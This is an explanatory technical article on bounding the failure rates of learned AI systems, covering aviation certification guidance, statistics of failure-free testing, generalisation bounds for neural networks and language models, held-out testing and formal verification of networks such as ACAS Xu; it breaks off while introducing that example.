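# Bounding what a learned AI system will do, and tightening the bound through operational testing

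## What it means to bound a learned system's behaviour

Bounding a learned system's behaviour means stating a limit on what the system will do, usually an upper limit on how often it fails, and backing that limit with evidence. A learned system, such as an image recogniser or a language model, gets its behaviour from training. Engineers choose a general-purpose algorithm and give it data, and it adjusts numbers inside the system until the system's outputs fit the data. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, so engineers can't check it against a design, and a tested limit has to serve some of the purposes that the design used to serve.

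In a visual landing guidance system, a neural network receives pictures from a camera on an aircraft that is coming in to land. It must report whether each picture contains a runway and where the runway lies, and the pilot or autopilot uses the report to line up the aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on one such system with the company Daedalean and includes the case in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). An assessor most wants to know how often the network will miss a runway that is there.

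### No design to check against

An engineer writing ordinary aircraft software starts from a requirement on the whole aircraft, derives requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and can point to the code that meets them. An inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it serves. This tracing fails for a trained network. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) attributes the failure to an implementation that is "learned, rather than designed". A designer can require the network to find the runway, but cannot derive from that requirement the thousands of weights, which are the numbers that training sets, or trace a given weight back to any requirement.

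Engineers specify the shape of the network, the training procedure, and the score that training tries to improve. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan write, borrowing from a 2003 NASA paper, that the design of such systems determines "how they learn, but not what they will learn".

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that, in a learned component, training examples take the place of the written functional specification that an ordinary component has, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples will get an output between theirs. Networks do not always behave this way. The report describes a classifier meant to tell bears from dogs that relied on snow in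 the background as evidence of bears. A runway network could similarly come to rely on the mown grass beside the tarmac, and no document would show it.

Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost any single picture exercises almost every unit, which makes full coverage easy to reach. Other checks still work on the code around the network. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a standard bug-finding tool over the source code of YOLO, a widely used object recogniser, and found, among other things, unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible weights. The computer would then be running a different network from the one tested, so a limit on the tested network's errors may not hold.

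EASA addresses this problem with a process it calls learning assurance. The process shifts scrutiny to the completeness of the data, the training and the verification of that training, to build confidence that the trained model will perform adequately on new operational data. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), a newer version of the guidance, released in June 2026, also covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and more fully automated systems.

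### The working cycle

In outline, engineers state a limit on what the system will do, test the system against it before release, keep checking that the limit holds in service, and tighten or withdraw it as evidence comes in.

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) describes the part before release. Engineers train the system, estimate its error probabilities in controlled experiments, and compare these with a theoretical limit of the kind that learning theory computes from the training data. If the limit is too loose, they add data, especially "edge cases" and near misses, and repeat the process. Kaindl and Kramer note that adding edge cases may break the theory's assumption that the training data has the same mix of cases as the data met in use. They call the result a heuristic use of statistics, though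 a more reliable one than working from measured errors alone.

To bound a system's behaviour after release, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) borrows the idea of a driver's licence. A licence covers certain vehicles on certain roads, and it requires enough evidence for that use rather than proof. The paper's example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights and has trouble with wind. The authority might license it first for light winds over flat ground, later for stronger winds or for ground with obstacles but not both together, and finally for general use. Data from licensed flights count towards the next licence, so testing "does not (and should not) end" when the drone enters service. Permission can also shrink. If a system keeps learning and then does worse on new tests, its operators may be able to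 reset it to the state in which it first entered service. A monitor that detects a growing gap between the system's decisions and the intended ones can trigger a recall.

Evidence can therefore improve a limit by lowering the number for the same conditions or by extending the same number to wider conditions. The runway camera might start with a claim that it misses the runway in at most one in 100 daylight approaches in clear air. Further approaches without a miss in those conditions would support a lower figure, while approaches without a miss at dusk would support adding dusk to the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system may operate. If haze had also been added, a cluster of misses in haze would lead to its removal.

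Tate and colleagues offer a framework but acknowledge that few of the methods needed to apply it exist. Even in safety engineering, the most advanced field for this purpose, they found few concrete methods for using test results to argue for a licence.

### Three things a limit can apply to

A limit on the error rate might be that, over the long run, the network misses the runway on at most one approach in 1,000. We can't tell from this limit which approaches it will miss.

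A limit on the output for a given set of inputs holds for every input in that set but does not cover inputs outside it. An engineer might prove that the network still finds the runway in every picture that differs from a given one only by a slight change in brightness. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that such results add much to a safety argument, because the choice of which changes to allow around each picture is arbitrary and nobody can list in advance the pictures that the camera will take. Proving something more general, such as that the network reports a runway whenever there is one, would require a mathematical definition of what a runway looks like in an array of pixels, which no one has.

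The third kind of limit applies to the effect on the surrounding system. For example, the aircraft must stay inside a corridor around the approach path, whatever the network reports. Aviation and road traffic already have such rules. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017) gives examples including a vertical separation of 1,000 feet between civil aircraft and a gap of at least 10 metres to the car in front. Engineers can build a monitor for a rule like that without knowing anything about the network. Rules such as "do not behave erratically" are much harder to turn into something a monitor can measure.

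Kaindl and Kramer propose using the limit on a network's error rate to calculate a limit on the probability of a hazard, then comparing the result with the hazard rate that a safety authority tolerates. In an invented example, if the network misses the runway on at most one approach in 1,000 and the pilot fails to catch one miss in 100, the hazard arises on at most one approach in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which is doubtful here because haze that hides the runway from the camera also makes it harder for the pilot to see. Kaindl and Kramer also add the risk that the computer running the network breaks down.

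### What a clean test record supports

The simplest bound from testing comes from a run of trials without a single failure. Let $p$ be the failure probability, the chance that the network fails on one approach under stated conditions. It gets through one approach with probability $1-p$. If the approaches are independent and $p$ is the same for each, it gets through $n$ of them with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

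A large $p$ makes a long clean run unlikely. The assessor picks a threshold for "unlikely", conventionally 5%, and rules out every value of $p$ for which a clean run would be less likely than that. The largest surviving value solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

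With 3,000 failure-free approaches, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.001, or one failure in 1,000. If the true failure rate were 0.001, the chance of 3,000 approaches without a failure would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, which is 0.0497, or just under 5%. With 30,000 failure-free approaches, the limit falls to about 0.0001. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes a smaller increase, from 3,000 failure-free trials to about 4,600 for the same limit of 0.001.

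The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. An assessor who applies the rule to many projects will state a false limit at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of being better than 0.001. To make that claim, an assessor would need a belief about the network from before the tests, as in a Bayesian analysis. The formula above does not use one.

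A test plan that tolerates one failure needs roughly 4,700 trials to support the same limit of 0.001. Retries also weaken the evidence, but less obviously. If a team trains twenty networks that each fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 approaches, it can expect about one of them to get through 3,000 trials without a failure by luck. A team that retrains after every failure and reports only the final clean run can no longer claim 95% confidence, unless it planned for the repeats and ran more trials to account for them. This mistake is easy to make because the working cycle sends engineers back to training whenever a limit is too loose.

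### One profile, independent trials

The number $p$ belongs to the network and its conditions together. Assessors call the mix of situations that a system meets in use, and how often each occurs, its operational profile. Suppose the runway network misses one runway in 10,000 in clear air and one in 100 in haze (again, invented figures). If a tenth of approaches are hazy, the overall failure probability is

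$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0011.$$

If the aircraft moves to a coast where half the approaches are hazy, the figure rises to about 0.005, nearly five times its previous value, even though the network's weights are unchanged. Test approaches support a limit for the aircraft's intended service only if testers draw them from the same profile as that service.

The other condition is that the trials are independent, which camera data can easily violate. At 30 pictures a second, a camera collects 3,000 pictures in 100 seconds, all of the same runway in the same light. If the network handles the first picture correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the whole sequence provides little more evidence than one trial. Counting each approach as one trial is better, and spreading the approaches over many runways, seasons and times of day is better still.

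Van Wesel and Goodloe list as the most common assumption in machine learning that samples are independent and come from one distribution. They judge it always invalid to some degree, because data in service rarely have quite the same distribution as training data. A slight mismatch shifts the limit slightly, but a situation missing from the tests may have any failure probability. The National Academies committee describes a similar difficulty with novelty detectors, components that raise an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. An estimate of how well they work assumes that future novelties will resemble the ones engineers thought of, and nobody can test that assumption before deployment.

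### Frozen models and online learning

The formula also assumes that the network stays the same from the first trial to the last. This is true of a frozen model, whose weights do not change in service. The FAA calls such systems "learned AI" and expects to assess them much like other equipment, with tests before approval and monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer may record data in flight and use them to train a better version, but each new version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the system can be updated. The National Academies committee recommends an "outer loop" in which engineers detect novel situations, collect data on them and retrain. This also produces a series of frozen models, and a separate claim must be established for each.

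A system that learns online keeps changing while it is in service, so its failure probability may differ on every trial. A run of trials without failure then supports, at best, a limit on the average failure probability of past versions, and the next version could be worse. The FAA points out that nobody can qualify each version of such a system, so any assurance has to cover the learning process itself. It treats this problem as a research topic. Tate and colleagues would retest these systems at intervals or whenever an event calls for it.

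Engineers disagree about where a limit should come from. Learning theorists compute it from the training data and a measure of how flexible the model is, before the system operates. Advocates of formal verification want a mathematical proof about the trained network that covers every input in a stated set. Many control engineers prefer to leave the network unchanged and add a simpler, trusted mechanism that takes over near a safety limit. Some of them let incoming data widen that limit. Reliability assessors combine the system's operating record with what they had good reason to believe beforehand. Others think that for the most dangerous uses, no limit on behaviour is enough unless engineers also understand what the network has learned.

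## The case for bounds from statistical learning theory

Learning theorists hold that engineers can put an upper bound on a model's error rate without working out what the model has learned. A model does better on its training examples than on new ones to the extent that it has fitted accidents of the training examples. If a training procedure chooses from few models and has many examples to fit, it is unlikely to find a model that fits them all by accident. Theorists can therefore use the range of models available and the number of examples to bound the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data.

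### The description-length bound

The simplest derivation starts with a model that someone fixed before collecting any data. Try it on $n$ independent examples from the distribution it will meet in use. Each example is either an error or not, so the measured error rate is an average of $n$ independent results, and its expected value is the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average falls below its expected value by more than $t$:

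$$P(\text{true error} - \text{measured error} > t) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

A trained model was not fixed beforehand. Training picked it because it does well on the same examples that now measure it. The remedy is to make the claim for every model that training could have picked. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. At most $2^k$ different models have a description of $k$ bits, so the chance that any of them has a gap above $t$ is at most $2^k e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a chosen failure chance $d$ and solving for $t$ gives

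$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-d$ over the draw of the examples, the bound holds for all the models at once, so it holds for the one that training picked, no matter how training picked it or what that model has learned.

With a million training examples and $d = 0.05$, the formula gives a gap of about 3.3 for a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, or 32 million bits in total. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out no possible error rate. If engineers can compress the network to 10,000 bits, the gap falls to about 0.06. A runway network that got 1% of its training pictures wrong would then have a true error rate of at most about 7%, provided the million pictures were independent.

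The formula becomes vacuous once the model's description is longer than about 2.9 bits per training example. Bounding the gap at 0.01 with a million examples requires a description shorter than 300 bits, or about 35 characters of text.

The compressed version must be the one that goes into service, and engineers must choose the decompression method before they see the training data. If they don't fix the length $k$ in advance, they need a code that marks where each description ends, which adds about $2\ln k$ to the numerator. When $k$ is 10,000 bits, this adds about 18 to a total of more than 6,900.

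### VC dimension, stability and PAC-Bayes

Counting bits treats two models as different even if they give the same answer on every example. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, in work published in 1971, counted patterns of answers instead. The VC dimension $D$ of a class of models is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3, because a line can split three points (if they are not in a row) however one likes, and no set of four points allows this. One common form of the resulting bound is

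$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(D \ln\frac{2en}{D} + \ln\frac{4}{d}\right)}.$$

The bound assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use, and that the class of models is chosen before anyone looks at the data. A linear classifier with 50 inputs has $D = 51$, so a million examples limit the gap to about 0.07. For common kinds of neural network, $D$ is at least roughly the number of weights. With a million weights and a million examples, the formula gives a limit of 3.7.

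Improving the constant in the bound would not make this approach work. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that standard image networks can reach zero training error on randomly assigned labels, in which case they do no better than guessing on new data. A bound that depends only on the class of models has to allow for that outcome, even when the labels are real and the network generalises well.

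Stability bounds are based on the training procedure instead of the class. Suppose engineers replace one training example with another and retrain. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest change this can cause in the model's loss (a numerical score of how bad an answer is) on any input. Then the expected gap is at most $\varepsilon$, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in that the model has trained on it, and swapping the two changes the loss by at most $\varepsilon$.

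The difficulty is to find $\varepsilon$. Hardt, Recht and Singer, in *Train Faster, Generalize Better* (2016), derived a value for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_t \alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of step $t$ and $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. With $L = 1$, a thousand steps of size 0.01 and a million examples, the limit is 0.00002. This requires a smooth and convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, and steps that are not too large. Deep networks do not have convex losses. The result also limits the average gap over all the training sets that one might have drawn, so the particular model in hand could be worse.

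PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a model whose weights are partly random. Before seeing the data, the theorist chooses a prior $P$, a distribution over possible models. Training then produces another distribution, $Q$, and the system draws a model from $Q$ whenever it needs an answer. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\text{average gap under } Q \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/d)}{2n}}.$$

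The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, measures how far training has moved from the prior. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model, and $P$ gave that model a probability of $2^{-k}$, the divergence is $k \ln 2$, and the formula nearly reduces to the description-length bound. A spread-out $Q$ can be closer to the prior when many neighbouring settings of the weights work about equally well, because training then doesn't have to specify any of them precisely.

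### The first useful numbers for neural networks

Dziugaite and Roy used this advantage in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), which gave the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. They trained small networks to sort handwritten digits from MNIST into two groups, then searched for a distribution around the trained weights that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. The bounds on the error rate were roughly 16% to 22%, while the measured error of the randomised networks was about 3%. The networks had several hundred thousand weights or more and were trained on 55,000 examples.

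The limit applies to the randomised network, not to the ordinary one from which the search began. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that most results since 2017 share this weakness, because they hold only for a model that has been randomised, compressed or quantised (quantising rounds the weights to a few levels) and may be false for the original. An assessor can still use such a limit if the manufacturer is willing to deploy the modified model.

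### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its usual loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, giving every token equal probability results in a loss of 15.62 bits, so a bound above that figure is vacuous. Hoeffding's inequality requires the loss to have an upper limit, and this loss has none, so theorists mix a small share of even guessing into the model's predictions to stop any probability from getting too close to zero.

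Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous results in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They treated each document as one example. Since a training set has far fewer documents than a model has weights, they had to compress the model heavily. Their method, SubLoRA, trains only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random projection turns into low-rank changes to the network's weights. SubLoRA gave a non-vacuous bound on how often the model's first choice of next token is wrong, while low-rank changes without the projection gave a vacuous one. However, the model compressed with SubLoRA wrote ungrammatical text.

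*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) gets round this problem by counting tokens instead of documents. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to tokens, because those in a document depend on one another, so the paper uses Azuma's inequality, a related result that allows each term to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 models to 2 bits each was enough compression. The limit on the average loss was 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion weights and 6.39 bits for the one with 70 billion, against 14.97 for guessing.

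The larger model has the looser limit because it takes more bits to describe. At 2 bits per weight, its 70 billion weights take 140 billion bits, and the description-length formula gives a gap of about 0.20 in the rate of wrong first choices. For the smaller model's 7 billion weights, it gives about 0.06. The published limits on wrong first choices are 58% for the larger model and 47.5% for the smaller one, so the increase in the gap outweighs the larger model's better fit.

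These figures bound the loss on newly drawn next tokens, with the contexts fixed to those in the data, so they give no guarantee for contexts that the data did not contain. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the loss tracks ability, though it comes from a handful of models in one family.

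Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the same kind of bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the best use of a fixed computing budget. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the model's compressed size divided by the number of training tokens, $V$ the vocabulary size and $\Sigma$ a measure of the variation in loss. Then

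$$\text{gap} \le \mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + \text{loss from rounding the weights}.$$

In a typical case, with 3 bits per weight, the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). Adding the training loss of about 2 nats puts the bound on the expected loss near 4, while guessing would give a loss of about 11. When Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, the variation and the rounding loss both fell as the models grew, but the two largest terms did not. They acknowledge that a bound on the loss on natural text may matter less than a bound on the quality of what a model writes.

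*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on something smaller than the weights, the number of active features in a dictionary that describes the model's internal activity. The paper reports a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, barely below the 15.62 bits from guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives 17.97. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 Small bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

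Engineers can also leave the weights alone and search for a good prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens. If all of them are treated as equally likely, the bound on the gap is 1.05 with 100 examples, which is vacuous, and 0.33 with 1,000. The paper instead uses a prior that favours some prompts, so that the likely ones need fewer bits.

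*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the language-model result closest to a failure probability. It bounds the share of tasks that a model gets right in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The researchers first trained an unrestricted "teacher", then trained a "student" to imitate it. The student had only 3,984 adjustable numbers, added to a fixed model with 4 billion weights. With each number rounded to one of five levels, the student's changes took up between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. For mathematics, the description-length formula gives a gap of about 0.077 from 7,726 bits and 456,285 training prompts. The published lower limits on accuracy, which include some smaller corrections, are 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original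 model's.

A model's answers are random, which would normally complicate the proof. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used to choose each token as part of the input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt and those numbers. Their bound counts only the student's changes, so the proof also requires the underlying model to be independent of the prompts. The prompts come largely from public datasets, and if the underlying model had already been trained on some of them, the bound would no longer follow. The bound also holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the training set.

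### Whether uniform convergence can explain generalisation

Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means showing that measured error is close to true error for every model in some set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019) that this strategy can fail even in its most favourable form, where the set contains only the models that training would produce from typical data.

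Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a part that determines the label and a long list of random noise values. Gradient descent gives some weight to both. The noise in a new input is nearly unrelated to the noise in the training set, so it hardly affects the answer, and the classifier is almost always right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example produces a set exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. But the classifier's weights line up with the original noise, so it gets every altered example wrong.

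A uniform claim has to cover typical models on typical training sets, including this model on the altered set. The model's measured error on that set is 100% while its true error is near zero, so the bound on the difference between them cannot be much less than 1. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a neural network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart. They also evaluated several published bounds that depend on the size of the weights, and found that the bounds grew with more training data while the test error fell.

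One reply is that the example rules out only a stronger guarantee than a safety bound needs. The classifier looks far worse than it is on the altered set, whereas a safety bound has to rule out models that look better than they are. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), studied a linear regression problem and confirmed that two-sided uniform convergence could not explain why learning works there. They argued that a weaker version, which considers only models with small weights that fit the training data perfectly, could explain it. Their explanation covers one simple problem and doesn't give a numerical bound for a deep network.

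Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) replied differently in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposing to apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate for the trained model and separately bound the difference between the two. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) turned a similar idea into a practical procedure in *Bound to Disagree*. They train a surrogate whose error is easy to bound and count how often it disagrees with the trained network on unlabelled examples. The network's true error is at most the surrogate's true error plus the true rate of disagreement.

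For a network with a measured error of 0.50% on MNIST, a compressed surrogate gave an upper limit on the error of 3.45% at 99% confidence. A bound based on the size of the weights gave about 300 million per cent on MNIST. For a larger network with a measured error of 5.84% on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a PAC-Bayes surrogate gave a limit of 28.13%. The surrogate method produces a usable limit for an unmodified network, but on CIFAR10 the limit is nearly five times the measured error.

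### Testing on examples kept back

The tightest limits that Bazinet and colleagues report are 1.79% for MNIST and 17.36% for CIFAR10. Both come from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Such a test needs no theory about the model's complexity. If testers keep examples back from training, the model is already fixed when it meets them, so Hoeffding's inequality applies without the factor of $2^k$:

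$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $d = 0.05$, the gap is about 0.012. Zhu and colleagues needed 456,285 prompts and a heavily compressed model to get the gap down to 0.077 in mathematics. Holding out 10,000 of those prompts would have given a bound six times tighter on any model, compressed or not.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when errors are rare. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) recommends using the exact binomial distribution, which extends the $3/n$ rule for tests with no errors to any number of errors. The bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is at least $d$. With 50 errors in 10,000 examples, this gives about 0.63%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.7%.

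Retries weaken this evidence too, and the union bound gives the cost. If engineers test $M$ models and keep the best, $M$ takes the place of $2^k$:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/d)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the gap rises from 0.012 for one model to 0.022 for 1,000 models. This assumes that engineers settled on the 1,000 models before seeing any test results. If they use each result to design the next model, they could have reached many more models than they tried.

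The case for training bounds is therefore strongest where labelled examples are too scarce to hold any out for testing, or where the aim is to understand why learning works. An assessor who has both a training bound and a test bound can combine them, most simply by calculating each with half the failure chance and taking the smaller. For 10,000 test examples, this raises the test gap from 0.012 to 0.014, a small increase to accept given that the training bound may be tighter.

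Langford proposed a closer combination in 2002, which relies on the test examples being independent of the training examples. For each possible true error rate, the assessor calculates the probability of a training result at least as good as the one observed, and does the same for the test result. The assessor rules out that error rate if the two results together are too improbable. One way to judge this is to multiply the two probabilities, but the product is small more often than either factor alone, so at $d = 0.05$ it has to fall below about 0.009 rather than 0.05. The combination helps most when the two bounds are similar. For the 10,000-bit model above, the training result cannot rule out any gap below 0.059, so it adds nothing to a test on 10,000 examples.

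Many recent training bounds already include something close to a held-out test. Bazinet and colleagues trained their PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR10 on 60% or 70% of its training data, used the result as the prior, and calculated the bound on the remainder. Training on that remainder changed the surrogate so little that its divergence from the prior was only 1.62 nats. If the divergence had been zero, the remainder would have been an ordinary held-out set. Their compressed surrogate for CIFAR10 also improved little, if at all, after the first stage of training.

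### Adding formal verification

A test example shows what a model does at one point, whereas a formal proof can cover a whole region of inputs. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, calculated how much such a proof could tighten a held-out bound. They suppose engineers have proved that a network makes no errors in some region and know the probability that a new input falls there, so errors can occur only outside that region.

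Walker and Lomuscio's main example has 100 test inputs, 5 of them errors, and $d = 0.05$. If the proved region contains about 21% of the probability, the chance that the bound is wrong falls from 5% to 2.5%. They list the same 21% as enough to halve the gap itself, but their explicit formula reduces the gap only from 0.122 to 0.111, and solving the underlying inequality numerically gives about 0.109. Testers could achieve the same improvement with about 26 more test inputs.

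The work is also purely theoretical, and no one knows in advance how likely an input is to fall in a proved region. Assessors would have to estimate this probability by counting how many further samples fall inside. Verification tools usually prove properties of small neighbourhoods around individual pictures, and a new photograph of a runway is unlikely to differ from an old one only by a slight change in brightness. Together, these neighbourhoods may therefore contain far less than 21% of the probability.

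*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applies verification to the training procedure to bound the stability value $\varepsilon$. The formula given above for $\varepsilon$ holds only for smooth, convex losses. Hardt, Recht and Singer also derived one for non-convex losses, but it still assumes a smooth loss and a known limit on how fast the loss can change. The paper instead uses Abstract Gradient Training, which follows the training run step by step but keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight instead of a single number. These limits contain all the weights that training could have produced if up to $k$ training examples had been replaced with anything else. Passing an input through the network with these ranges of weights gives a range for the loss, and the width of that range limits how much the replacements could change the loss on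 that input.

This calculation concerns one training set, while the expected gap is an average over all of them. To connect the two, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker calculate the instability at increasing distances from the observed set and discount it by a factor $e^{-\beta k}$ for $k$ replacements. If $B$ is the largest discounted value, then with probability at least $1-d$,

$$\text{expected gap} \le B \cdot \exp\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{d}} + \frac{n\beta^2}{8}\right).$$

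With the default choice of $\beta = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $d = 0.05$, the exponential factor is about 3.9 regardless of the number of examples. The method therefore loses a factor of about four compared with calculating $B$ directly, but it does not require a convex or smooth loss. It does require the ranges of weights to stay finite.

The experiments cover small classifiers that tell odd digits from even ones, tell animals from vehicles, or detect hate speech using inputs from a language model. In the main image and language experiments, the method handled only a small network on top of fixed features, typically with 16 hidden units and 500 training examples. Calculating the bounds for 100 values of $k$ took 2 to 3.5 seconds. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those from earlier methods that are also mathematically sound. They loosened as the networks got deeper, because the ranges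 widen at every layer. Longer training can also widen the ranges until the bound is vacuous.

They are less useful to an assessor for two reasons. First, the main result limits the gap averaged over training sets. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also derive a limit for the particular model, but they describe it as considerably looser. Second, the method usually needs its own validation examples, 1,000 in the image experiments and 500 in the hate-speech one. An assessor could instead use 1,000 fresh examples as a plain held-out test, which would limit the gap in the particular model's error rate to about 0.04 at 95% confidence, without any analysis of the training run.

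## The case for proving properties of the trained network

A frozen network is a fixed mathematical function. Engineers know every weight, and the same input always gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Advocates of formal verification therefore try to settle mathematically whether, for example, a network could ever output an instruction to carry on when another aircraft is close ahead. They choose a region of inputs and try to prove that no input in it leads to a forbidden output.

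A proof that a trained network never produces a forbidden output for any input in a given region uses no test sample, so it has no confidence level. It also doesn't depend on the operational profile, meaning how often each situation occurs in use, because it covers every input in the region. Retraining the network invalidates the proof, but repeating it takes computer time, whereas engineers must restart a record of failure-free tests from zero. The drawbacks are that engineers must specify the region and the forbidden outputs exactly, and the computation can be enormous.

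### Interval bounds and case splitting

Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a network with one input $x$, two neurons and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1. The simplest way to bound $y$ is to pass the whole range through the network one step at a time. The first neuron receives $x$, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second receives $-x$, which has the same range as $x$, so its output also lies between 0 and 1. Their sum, $y$, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

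This interval bound is true but loose. The network computes the absolute value of $x$, which never exceeds 1. For $y$ to reach 2, $x$ would have to be 1 at the first neuron and −1 at the second. The calculation keeps a range for each neuron but doesn't account for both depending on the same input. In a deep network, the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact range of $y$. If $x$ is at least 0, the first neuron outputs $x$ and the second outputs 0, so $y$ lies between 0 and 1. If $x$ is at most 0, the neurons swap roles and the limits are the same. In general, once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function of its input, and linear programming can find its exact extremes. But $n$ neurons give up to $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

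Modern tools put off splitting by using better bounds. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. When we add the two lines, $x$ cancels and the upper limit on $y$ is exactly 1, without any split. In most networks, the limit is not exact because the lines can lie above the neurons' true outputs. At $x = 0$, for example, they allow each neuron an output of one half, although both outputs are really 0. If these gaps prevent a proof, the tool splits a neuron or an input range in two, recalculates the bounds on each part, and drops every part where the new bounds prove the property.

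### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used dynamic programming to score each advisory in millions of encounter states, and stored the scores in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the best score.

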